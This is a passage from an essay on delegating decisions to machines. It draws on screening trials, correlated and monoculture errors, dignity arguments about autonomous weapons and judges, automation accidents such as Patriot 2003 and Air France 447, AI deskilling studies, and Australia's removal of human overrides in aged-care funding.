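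Medicine has stronger experiments, though they usually test a less complete form of delegation. In the MASAI trial, Kristina Lång of Lund University and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with a program that scored each scan for risk. In the program's group, one radiologist read each scan, or two if it was among the riskiest, with the program's findings on screen. In the 2025 results, screening with the program found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, against 5.0 with standard screening, with a similar rate of false alarms and 44 per cent fewer readings. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, but follow-up results from 2026 suggest that not all were harmless. Slightly fewer women in the program's group had a cancer appear between screenings, 1.55 per thousand against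 1.76.

Random assignment removes most of the doubts about comparability that affect the crash data. The trial is good evidence that a program can replace the second reader, but it doesn't show what would happen without the first, because a radiologist still looked at every scan.

### The same error rate with different errors

Machines do match or beat people on some agreed measures, but a single measure can hide large differences. Suppose the claims officer and the program each decide 10,000 claims and get 500 wrong. The officer wrongly refuses 100 disabled people and pays 400 people who do not qualify. The program wrongly refuses 400 and wrongly pays 100. Both have an error rate of 5 per cent, but the program leaves four times as many disabled people without money.

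Whether the program is worse depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a wrongful payment, the officer's errors do 100 × 5 + 400 = 900 units of harm and the program's do 400 × 5 + 100 = 2,100. If a wrongful payment is five times as bad, the totals swap.

This is a problem for Moor's exception, because choosing between the two partly means choosing which values take priority. Deborah Johnson, another pioneer of computer ethics, argues in a reply, *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* (2025), that values are so intertwined with computer decision-making that people cannot keep computers from choosing them. A defender of Moor could answer that the agency decides how bad each error is and the program only applies that decision. That works if someone writes the ratio down, but a program trained on 50,000 old files picks up whatever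 ratio the old decisions implied, which perhaps no one ever chose.

The agency can fix some of this by counting each kind of error separately and adjusting the program's threshold. Moor's exception still applies, but it then requires people to find and choose the values in ordinary decisions, rather than barring computers from a small class of grand ones.

### Errors that happen together

An error rate also doesn't show whether errors come one at a time or all at once. Suppose there are again 10,000 claims, each with a 5 per cent chance of error. If many officers decide them and their errors are independent, the expected number of wrong decisions is 10,000 × 0.05 = 500. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically is from 500, is √(10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 22. In nearly every batch, between 450 and 550 claimants get a wrong decision.

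Now suppose one rule decides every claim, and there is a 5 per cent chance the rule is wrong for everyone. The expected number of wrong decisions is still 500, but the actual number is either zero or 10,000, and the standard deviation is 10,000 × √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 2,179. Australia's Robodebt scheme came close to this case, because it used a single averaging rule to raise unlawful debts against hundreds of thousands of people.

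The difference also matters to a claimant who asks for a review. A second officer who decides the claim independently repeats the first officer's error in 5 per cent of cases. A program with no built-in randomness repeats its error every time it is run on the same file. An appeal to that program therefore cannot help a claimant whose file it misread, even if the program is more accurate than any officer.

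Most real programs lie between these extremes. A program that misreads one clinic's forms might get close to 500 claims wrong in every batch. The total would be stable, but the errors would fall on that clinic's patients each time, and rerunning the program would not correct them.

Human errors are not independent either. Officers attend the same training, read the same manual and may share the same prejudice about, say, claimants with depression, so even a large office can make many errors together. A weak correlation is enough to have a large effect. If the errors on any two files have a correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always occur together, the standard deviation of the number of errors in 10,000 claims is √(475 × (1 + 9,999*ρ*)). With *ρ* at 0.01, it rises from 22 to about 219.

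A second officer's opinion is a better check. Suppose two officers' errors on the same file have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because some files are hard for everyone. The chance that the second repeats the first one's error is then 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95, or about 34 per cent. This is much higher than the 5 per cent expected if their errors were independent, but the second officer still corrects roughly two errors out of three.

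An incident in Austin shows both kinds of shared error. According to a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a driverless Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in January 2026. Four other vehicles passed the bus illegally. A remote worker then wrongly told the Waymo that the bus's signals were not active, so it drove past too, and another car followed it.

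The other five drivers had all made the same mistake, but shared software gives Waymo an advantage, because it can install a correction in its whole fleet and nobody can do that for every driver in Texas. TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the company had updated every affected car by mid-November 2025, after earlier incidents of its cars passing school buses. The January incident still happened, two months after the update.

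Shared software can also fail everywhere at once. When a power cut in December 2025 knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco, Waymo cars froze and caused traffic jams, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Such an event would hardly affect the company's crash rate, which counts collisions. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of frozen robotaxis during an earthquake, flood or fire.

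### Many institutions using one model

A claimant refused by one agency usually has nowhere else to go, but a job applicant can try another employer. That helps less if every employer uses the same software. Researchers call this *algorithmic monoculture*, after the practice of planting a single crop. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports that more than 60 per cent of Fortune 100 companies used the same service to screen CVs. It also cites Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's argument that shutting the same people out everywhere is unfair to them even if overall accuracy is high.

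Using different models may not help much if they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. One likely cause is overlapping training data. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) found that sharing training data reliably made the same individuals more likely to receive bad outcomes from every system, though sharing an underlying model had mixed effects.

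*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models will fail together more often than chance predicts simply because some questions are hard. How excessive their agreement looks depends on how the researcher defines independence. The same caution applies to two officers who both misjudge a difficult file.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, gave ten language models a job advertisement and two invented candidates, and asked which candidate to interview. They tested each model before and after *post-training*, the later training that turns a system that continues text into a useful assistant. The share of candidates whom all ten models rejected rose from 5.6 per cent before post-training to 17.3 per cent after. Across demographic groups, the share after post-training ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent, mainly because the models had become less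 favourable to older applicants.

The models agreed more partly because post-training also made them better at matching skills to jobs. It is not a fault if ten good judges all reject an unsuitable candidate. The models were also fairly small and publicly downloadable, and larger ones might behave differently. But the age bias is harder to excuse. Bone and colleagues contrast it with a large field experiment by Kline and colleagues (2022), which found that racial discrimination by human employers varied greatly between companies. Human employers do share prejudices, but in that study applicants still had a better chance at some companies than at others.

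*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves mathematically that an algorithm can be better for each employer individually but worse for all of them together. Suppose two firms hire in turn. If they share a ranking, the second firm takes the next name on a list that may be wrong. If the second firm makes its own ranking, it adds new information about the remaining candidates and may find a good one whom the first firm underrated. This gain can outweigh the greater accuracy of the shared algorithm.

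Hedden and Raghavan (2026) have since defended monoculture in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, arguing that shared algorithms need not exclude more people. With 100 candidates for 90 jobs, ten people end up without work whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. Monoculture may change who those ten are, and could make discrimination easier to find, because investigators need to examine only one ranking. They accept that varied algorithms bring more information, but suggest that a shared system could combine those algorithms, if that proves practical.

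Hedden and Raghavan's argument about numbers depends on a fixed supply of jobs. It does not carry over to disability benefits, where the law entitles everyone who meets the test, so one wrongful refusal does not free a place for somebody else. If several agencies used one program to apply similar tests, a misreading could exclude the same woman from all of them without helping anyone. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that the result changes when each decision depends on a fixed threshold. They consider such thresholds unrealistic for hiring, but public benefits normally use them.

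### Being killed by something that cannot grasp it

All these problems concern accuracy, so better machines could in principle solve them. Another objection, which would remain even if a machine never made a mistake, is that some decisions are so serious that the person affected has a claim to have them made by someone who understands what is at stake.

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, applied this to autonomous weapons in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality" and should therefore not have the power of life and death over people. The philosopher Peter Asaro had made a related case in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012). The core of the argument is roughly this:

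1. To kill someone deliberately without violating his dignity, the killer must at least recognise him as a person and consider whether to take his life.
2. A machine cannot do this, because it doesn't understand what a life or a death is.
3. So a machine that selects and kills a person violates his dignity, even if he is a lawful target and it makes no error.

Supporters are thinking of cases like the bathing soldier's. If a machine selects him, there may be no moment when anyone could have spared him.

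In *The Ethics and Morality of Robotic Warfare* (2016), the American political scientist Michael Horowitz questioned the first step. Soldiers have long used artillery, high-altitude bombing and mines to kill people they never considered as individuals. If dignity requires someone to think about each victim, much of ordinary war already violates it. Supporters of the dignity argument can accept this and condemn those weapons too, but then the argument is no longer specifically about machines. Or they can say it is enough for a commander to consider the attack as a whole. In that case, Wood's soldier, who sets an autonomous weapon's targets and limits before launching it, might also meet the requirement.

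The second step depends on what it means to grasp something. A functionalist would not rule out a future machine that grasped what death is, though it is hard to see what test would show that it did. One can reject present weapons without settling that question, because a program that matches camera images to a list of targets plainly grasps nothing about the people in them.

Even people who accept the whole argument have to say how much dignity matters compared with saving lives. Suppose that human crews would kill fifty bystanders in a campaign and autonomous weapons would kill thirty. Insisting on human crews would then mean twenty more deaths, and those twenty people would probably rather live than have a person consider whether to kill them. If the numbers were equal, dignity could easily be reason enough to choose human crews. Amanda Sharkey, a British computer scientist, concluded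 in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019) that opponents of autonomous weapons should not rest their case on dignity alone, partly because people understand the word in many different ways.

This is a stronger argument against equivalence than against delegation. Even if a machine's killing lacks something morally important that a soldier's has, using the machine might still be right because of the lives it saves.

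### A right to a human judge

The same idea fits courts better, because judges do consider the people in front of them one at a time. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued that in a democracy, those who judge should themselves be open to judgement. A judge who sends a man to prison could one day stand trial herself under the same law, which makes the trial something that citizens do to one another as equals. A machine can never be a defendant, so its verdict would lack this quality even if it always matched the one a perfect judge would give.

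Every judge is formally subject to the law, but a well-paid judge is very unlikely to face eviction or a charge of stealing food. If the mere possibility of facing such a case is enough, it is not clear why the person who decides the case must be the one who could face it. Citizens who could all face trial might vote to use a machine, and each would then be subject to a system they had chosen together. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that citizens vote once, on a general policy, while a defendant needs someone to take responsibility for their particular sentence.

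Another defence of human judges appeals to mercy. The law firm Fieldfisher draws a parallel with equity, the body of rules that English judges developed to reduce the injustice of applying the law too strictly. An algorithm might apply a rule strictly where a person would see that the result was unjust. But this is partly a claim about accuracy. If a machine could learn when strict application is unjust, which Moor thought at least conceivable, the parallel would be a much weaker argument for human judges.

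European data protection law gives these defenders some support because it grants people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Aziz Huq, an American legal scholar, doubts that such a right protects the things people care about. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he examined accuracy, the chance to be heard, reason-giving and dignity, and found that none of them reliably favours a human decision-maker. Human judges can be biased, and their real reasons can be as hard to discover as a machine's. He suggested that people might do better with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, one from a system that others have properly tested for error and bias.

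Huq's reply works well against someone who wants a human judge as a means to fair results, but less well against someone who values having a human judge for its own sake. Moor's framework can include that value, since he told people to count all of their values, and facing a human judge could be one of them. But it cannot easily accommodate the idea that the defendant has a claim to a human judge that the state may not trade away, however much the machine would improve everyone else's trials.

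### Whether people find machine decisions less fair

Experiments might reveal whether many people value human judgement for its own sake. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray ran nine studies for *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), using imagined cases in driving, law, medicine and war. Participants generally preferred a person to decide, even when told that the machine's decision had turned out well. This preference was associated with a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel, which is close to the dignity argument.

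Other experiments found that the reaction depends on the task. In *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee described workplace decisions to participants and varied only whether a manager or an algorithm had made them. Participants rated the two as equally fair for tasks that seem mechanical, such as scheduling shifts, but rated the algorithm as less fair for hiring and for evaluating someone's work. *In AI We Trust?* (2020), by Theo Araujo and colleagues, reported more favourable views. Its 958 Dutch participants worried about automated decisions in general, but often rated specific ones at least as highly as those of human experts.

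Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia came closest to testing the right to a human judge, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022). They asked American participants to rate the fairness of legal proceedings that differed in whether the judge was a person or an AI, whether there was a hearing, and whether people could understand the decision. With everything else equal, participants thought the human judge fairer. But a hearing and an understandable decision narrowed the gap, and participants rated an AI judge that offered both about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. The preference for human judges was linked mainly to a belief that they would be more accurate and thorough, rather than to anything distinctively human about them.

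All of these people were responding to short written stories, most had not yet used a chatbot, and none had a flat or a prison sentence at stake. A survey also cannot settle whether a defendant has a moral claim to a human decision, since people can be content with an unfair trial. But the last result is a problem for anyone who defends human judges by appealing to common intuition. If people prefer human judges mainly because they expect fewer mistakes, the preference may fade as machines improve, and the claim to a human decision will need a defence that does not rely on its popularity.

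## What changes when a machine takes over an operator's task

When the program replaced the claims officer, the office also lost the small unrecorded jobs that she did alongside her decisions. Engineers and psychologists who study how people work with machines think this is typical. Their main objection to treating a machine as equivalent to an operator is that it rarely fills the same role as the person it replaces, because taking over one task changes the tasks around it.

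### Dividing the work

An older approach treats tasks as separable. In 1951 a group of American psychologists led by Paul Fitts, who were helping to plan air traffic control, listed what people and machines each did better. They thought people were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, remembering relevant facts over long periods, generalising from particular cases, and exercising judgement. They thought machines were better at responding quickly and forcefully, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating and making other deductions, and doing many things at once.

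A designer who follows the list gives each task to the person or the machine, whichever does it better. In the claims office, the program would add up a claimant's earnings, and the officer would decide whether the man who sits in his brother's shop is working.

Machines have since caught up with people at much of what the list said people do better. Fitts's group warned that this could happen, and the method still works with an updated list. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the list as a rough but accurate description of what designers do, which is to automate whatever machines do better. They complain that its critics talk about partnership between people and machines without telling designers which tasks to automate. In 1962, however, Fitts himself called the attempt to make a list "trivial and somewhat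 misleading".

### The substitution myth

A deeper criticism of lists of who does what would apply even if every entry were correct. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, criticize what they call the *substitution myth*, the belief that a machine can replace a human activity without otherwise affecting the system. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that such lists fail because this belief is false. Automation changes the work itself, so the tasks that the designer divided up no longer exist in the same form.

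In 1997 Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings, who studied airline cockpits, compared the promised benefits of automation with what researchers had observed. The table lists the main differences, based on the version in Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues' *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013).

| Promised | Observed |
|---|---|
| The machine does the same work better | The work changes, and so do people's roles and habits |
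| People have less to do | People get new mental work, often when they are already busy |
| People can concentrate on the right answer | People have more activities to keep track of |
| People need to know less | People need new knowledge, and may lack the context to decide |
| The machine works on its own | The machine has to coordinate with people and other machines |
| People make fewer errors | New errors come from poor coordination between people and machines |

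The right-hand column lists things that can go wrong but doesn't estimate how often they do. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, accept that cockpit automation has benefited both safety and cost, and that most of the breakdowns they studied did no harm because pilots caught them. So automation can improve a system overall without being a simple substitution of machine for operator.

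### The work that is left over

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation changes the operator's job. Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process plants such as chemical works, argued that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong.

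Operators need skill to take over from a machine, and that skill fades without practice. Bainbridge described how an experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After years of watching the machine, the expert becomes something like a novice again. But he has to take over when the process is behaving strangely, so he needs more skill than before.

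The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have time to do this.

Even a motivated operator watching a machine cannot keep paying attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the company installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, he has no good way to tell which of its decisions are wrong. Someone monitoring the machine who has never done the work is in an even worse position because, as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) points out, he would not know what to look for.

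Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of supervisors at an automated plant would never have run it by hand, as the first had. At one plant she knew, the night shift switched the process to manual whenever the managers were away.

Her argument is strongest for systems that rarely fail but cannot simply stop, such as an aircraft in flight. She recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is easy and cheap. She also thought that some failures, such as those in certain nuclear reactors, happen too fast for anyone to intervene. She wrote that nobody should build a plant if no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

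### Surprises

An operator who supervises a machine has to know what the machine is about to do. This is harder when the machine has several *modes*, meaning settings in which the same instruction produces different behaviour, and can switch between them by itself. Woods and Sarter found that pilots often asked what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. The pilots usually discovered a misunderstanding only when the aircraft did something unexpected, such as flying straight through the altitude at which they expected it to level off.

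They found that such surprises are most likely when the machine acts without an immediate instruction, the operator does not fully understand it, and it gives little indication of what it is doing.

A machine can also hide a problem by compensating for it. If ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot may keep correcting for the imbalance until it can correct no further, then hand the pilot an aircraft that is already hard to control. A human co-pilot would probably have mentioned that the plane was getting heavy on one side. Christoffersen and Woods therefore want designers to make automation observable, so that people can see what it is doing and will do next, and directable, so that they can redirect it without taking over completely.

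These demands also tend to come when the pilots are busiest. They have time to study the displays while a flight is going well, but little need to. If something fails, they have to deal with the fault and the computer at the same time.

### A faster pace

Woods and Erik Hollnagel observed that people seldom spend the time a machine saves on resting, practising or checking its work. Their *law of stretched systems*, which Bradshaw and colleagues quote, holds that any improvement will be used to make the work faster and more intense until the system is at full capacity again.

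Suppose a claims officer handles 396 routine files a month, which take 20 minutes each, and 4 difficult ones, which take three hours each. The routine files take her 132 hours and the difficult ones 12, for a total of 144. If a program takes over the routine files, she has 12 hours of work left. Rather than pay twelve officers for 12 hours a month each, the agency will probably keep one and send her all 48 difficult files. She still works 144 hours, but every file is difficult, and she no longer sees the routine ones that taught her what an unusual file looks like.

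This "law" is a generalisation about organisations, and managers can choose to break it. They could keep two officers instead of one and have them decide some routine files by hand. But that would cost money, and saving money is often why the agency bought the program.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The American Patriot system, which shoots down missiles and aircraft, shows several of these problems together. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it destroyed two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado in March and an American F-18 in April, killing three people.

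In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, as in the older Hawk system, an operator had to authorise each shot. Patriot also had an automatic mode, which fired unless someone stopped it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who worked on the system for decades, traces this mode to Safeguard, a system for intercepting missiles in a nuclear war. Safeguard was meant to operate at the edge of space, in a war during which people would have tolerated great risks. Patriot had to work in lower airspace full of friendly aircraft. The Army at first told its crews not to use the automatic mode, but came to rely on it after using it against Iraqi missiles in 1991.

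The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) sets out what happened to the Tornado:

1. The plane was returning to its base in Kuwait. Its identification system, which should have answered a coded radio signal, had a fault that the crew did not know about.
2. As it descended, its flight path matched the pattern that Patriot's computer used to recognise anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The pattern was very broad, because it covered missiles from all over the world rather than those that Iraq was likely to have.
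3. The display told the Patriot crew that such a missile was coming straight at them. They checked for an identification signal and got no answer. They had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler signal.
4. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died.

The crew launched the missile, so the decision was nominally theirs, but the computer had taken over the task of identifying the object, and they had little means of checking its answer. Much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a wider picture of the airspace. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed.

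After this, Hawley writes, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready and destroyed the F-18. In manual mode, his order would have been a harmless precaution. He either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure.

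The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also blamed the poor performance of the identification system and weak links between air defence units. The board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because the system engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none of them caused damage.

Patriot's error rate depends on what its two mistakes are compared with. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft per 20,000 sorties. But by Hawley's count it fired on only 11 targets that it classified as missiles, so 18 per cent of those engagements were against friendly aircraft. The software was suited to a heavy missile attack, but this war had few missiles and a great many friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

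### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation office, the BEA, published its *Final Report* in 2012.

Pilots once learned how an aircraft handles at high altitude by flying it there. By 2009 the autopilot flew nearly all of an airliner's cruise, and the A330's computers normally stopped a pilot from raising the nose so far that the plane would *stall*, or lose most of its lift. Automation had therefore removed the routine practice and, most of the time, the danger that made it necessary. The BEA found that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable speed readings there.

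Ice crystals then blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The captain was on his rest break, and one of the two co-pilots pulled the nose up. The plane climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, lost speed and stalled. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall.

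The warnings made the stall harder to recognise. A stall alarm sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. Later the measured speed fell so low that the computer rejected it as invalid, and the alarm stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the alarm started again. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot had switched off, so he had not seen the situation develop. The plane hit the water less than three minutes later.

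Other crews had lost their speed readings in similar ways and flown on safely, so automation did not make the crash inevitable. Airbus and the airline also already knew that the probes could ice up. But the case closely fits Bainbridge's description, because the autopilot disconnected in conditions it could not handle and left the flying to pilots who had almost never flown the aircraft themselves in those conditions.

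### Skill and workload with newer AI

Recent studies have looked for the same effects in medicine and software, where the automated task is mostly mental.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors who look for growths in the bowel. Their four Polish centres had introduced a program that highlights possible growths on the screen, which they used in some examinations. The study looked at 1,443 examinations done without the program, and compared those from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

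The researchers did not assign patients at random, so the patients or the doctors' workload might have changed between the two periods. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations, so the doctors may instead have become less attentive when the program was off. Whether a doctor lost skill or attention hardly matters to a patient whose growth is missed, but attention is probably easier to restore.

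In a randomised experiment reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a code library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. Those with the assistant finished slightly faster, but the difference could have been due to chance. They averaged 50 per cent in a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a person needs most when supervising AI-written code. Those who asked the assistant for explanations did much better than those who let it write everything. The experiment covered only one short session, so it shows people failing to learn a new skill rather than losing an established one.

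*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI allowed on a random half. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. They spent less time writing code and more time writing instructions, waiting, and reviewing the AI's output. The slowdown is out of date. METR's follow-up in early 2026 pointed towards a speed-up with newer tools, although the effect was hard to measure because many programmers were by then reluctant to do tasks without AI. The shift from writing code to supervising AI has probably gone further since.

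For *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye spent eight months observing an American technology company with about 200 employees. Staff who adopted AI tools worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and let work spread into their breaks and evenings, often without being asked. Engineers also had to check and repair code that colleagues from other departments had produced with AI. A study of one company without a comparison group can't establish how common this is, but the result closely matches what the law of stretched systems predicts. A Straits Times column, *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, mentions another form of new work at Amazon, which has reportedly required senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by more junior ones.

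Automation can also reduce work, as it did for the radiologists in the Swedish breast-screening trial. In a 2025 trial with 238 doctors in California, one program that drafts notes from conversations with patients cut the time spent on each note by about 10 per cent compared with usual practice. A rival product made no clear difference. Doctors still had to check the drafts for mistakes. These results are all consistent with the effect depending on which task the machine takes and what managers do with the time it saves.

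### When no operator is left

Someone who favours full autonomy can accept all of this and blame partial automation. On this view, losing skill, attention and awareness is a problem only because designers still expect people to step in. People who never have to take over don't need to stay in practice. Lifts once had attendants who stopped them level with the floor, and nobody now worries that people have lost that skill.

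This reply is partly right, because a system with no operator has no handovers, and some of the worst failures were clumsy handovers. Air France 447 would probably have stayed in the air if a computer had held the nose and the engine power steady until the speed readings returned. Woods and Sarter cite estimates that failures of human performance contribute to 70 to 75 per cent of aviation accidents. That figure leaves out the flights on which a pilot corrected the automation and no accident followed, so it cannot show on its own whether removing pilots would prevent more accidents than it caused.

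A system without an operator also still depends on the people who design and maintain it. Bainbridge pointed out that designers make errors too, and that they have to anticipate what an operator could have dealt with on the day. The engineers who gave Patriot such a broad description of an anti-radiation missile had largely determined what would happen to the Tornado before Patriot's crew saw it. Without a crew, Patriot would still have had the same description and the same faulty signal, but there would have been no one who might have hesitated. Maintainers are still needed as well, since an aircraft without pilots relies on probes that do not ice up, and even the lift has a mechanic and someone who answers the emergency telephone.

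Driverless cars refer exceptions to remote human assistants, who respond to the cars' requests for help but do not steer them. In February 2026 Waymo told a United States senator that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or about one person for every 43 cars instead of one driver for each. This works well as long as the requests come at different times.

According to Waymo, during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 its cars treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them in a day, but sometimes requested confirmation from remote assistants first. So many cars sent requests at once that answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. With human drivers, each car would have had its own person to make the decision. Waymo responded by changing the software so that cars would need confirmation less often,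 which moved some of the work from the assistants to the engineers.

The claims office would face the same choice. Without the officer, the agency could hire someone to telephone claimants about missing pages and write software to detect sudden changes in a clinic's forms. The new arrangement might work better. But the agency would first have to find out that the officer had been doing these things, which she may never have mentioned to anyone.

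## When a person only approves what the machine decided

Many organisations keep the operator but have her approve the machine's recommendations. The agency could bring back the claims officer on these terms and send no letter until she clicked "approve". Every letter would again carry an official's name, but whether the decisions were hers would depend on what she could do before she clicked.

### What real approval requires

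Someone who approves a machine's recommendation makes a decision of her own only if she could have refused it and had some basis for doing so. She needs time to consider the case, information beyond the recommendation, the competence to judge the recommendation, the authority to refuse it, and no penalty for refusing. European data protection regulators' 2018 guidance on automated decisions similarly requires oversight to be more than "a token gesture" and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the result.

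Suppose the program recommends refusing the woman with multiple sclerosis. The officer used to spend 20 minutes on a routine file, but her manager now expects 60 approvals an hour. Her screen shows a score and a recommendation, but she has to open another system to find the neurologist's letter. She knows how to read such a letter, though that skill may fade, as Bainbridge warned. The rules let her reject the recommendation, but she then has to write a page of reasons, and her manager counts her rejections at her annual review.

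The person approving the program's decision has the authority and, for now, the competence, but little else. If she clicks "approve" after a minute, she seems to have added only her name to the decision.

An agency has good reason to watch how often its officers reject the program's decisions, because experts tend to see exceptions where there are none, as Meehl feared. Asking officers to explain their rejections is not a penalty if somebody reads the reasons and judges them fairly, but it becomes one when the manager counts the rejections without checking how many were right.

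### An assessor who may not disagree

In November 2025 Australia's government took away staff's authority to refuse a machine's decision in Support at Home, one of its largest care programmes. The programme pays for help that lets older people stay in their own homes. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then assigns a funding level and another sets the person's priority.

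There are eight funding levels, worth about A$10,700 to A$78,100 a year. Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* puts the cost of a one-level error at 5,300 to 20,000 dollars a year.

Guidance from May 2025 let assessors accept or adjust the tool's results, according to HelloCare (2025). By the end of October, officials were telling assessment organisations that staff had to accept the result whenever they recommended ongoing home support. The instructions appear in papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law. Assessors could still override the tool to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes. The department said it would monitor overrides and work with organisations whose staff did not follow the guidance.

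Under the Aged Care Act, an official called an assessment delegate formally decides each funding level by approving it. But the department reads the rules as allowing the delegate to approve only the level the algorithm produced, so the approval records that result without adding a judgement.

The department's main defence is consistency. If assessors can change the level, two people with the same needs may get different amounts of a limited budget because they had different assessors. The department also told assessors that the algorithm drew on data from more than 22,000 assessments. But Taylor Fry, the consultancy that reviewed those data for the department, had mainly considered whether they were good enough to build a system that would run alongside human funding decisions. The review's scope did not include whether the system would work well enough to replace the human decision-maker.

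The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, concluded in October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. He recommended a law allowing delegates to replace a result with their own decision if it is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes one family's complaint that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. However, EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) notes that the investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong.

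Appeals don't measure the error rate either. The department had received 834 requests for internal review by mid-2026, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. That is few for a system that completed more than 200,000 assessments in a year, but people who don't know how the algorithm decided their level have little to base an appeal on. The Senate passed a bill to restore the override, and in November 2026 a Senate committee again called for a change in the law (Yesil, 2026, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*). The government instead plans to introduce a review process for exceptional circumstances in January 2027.

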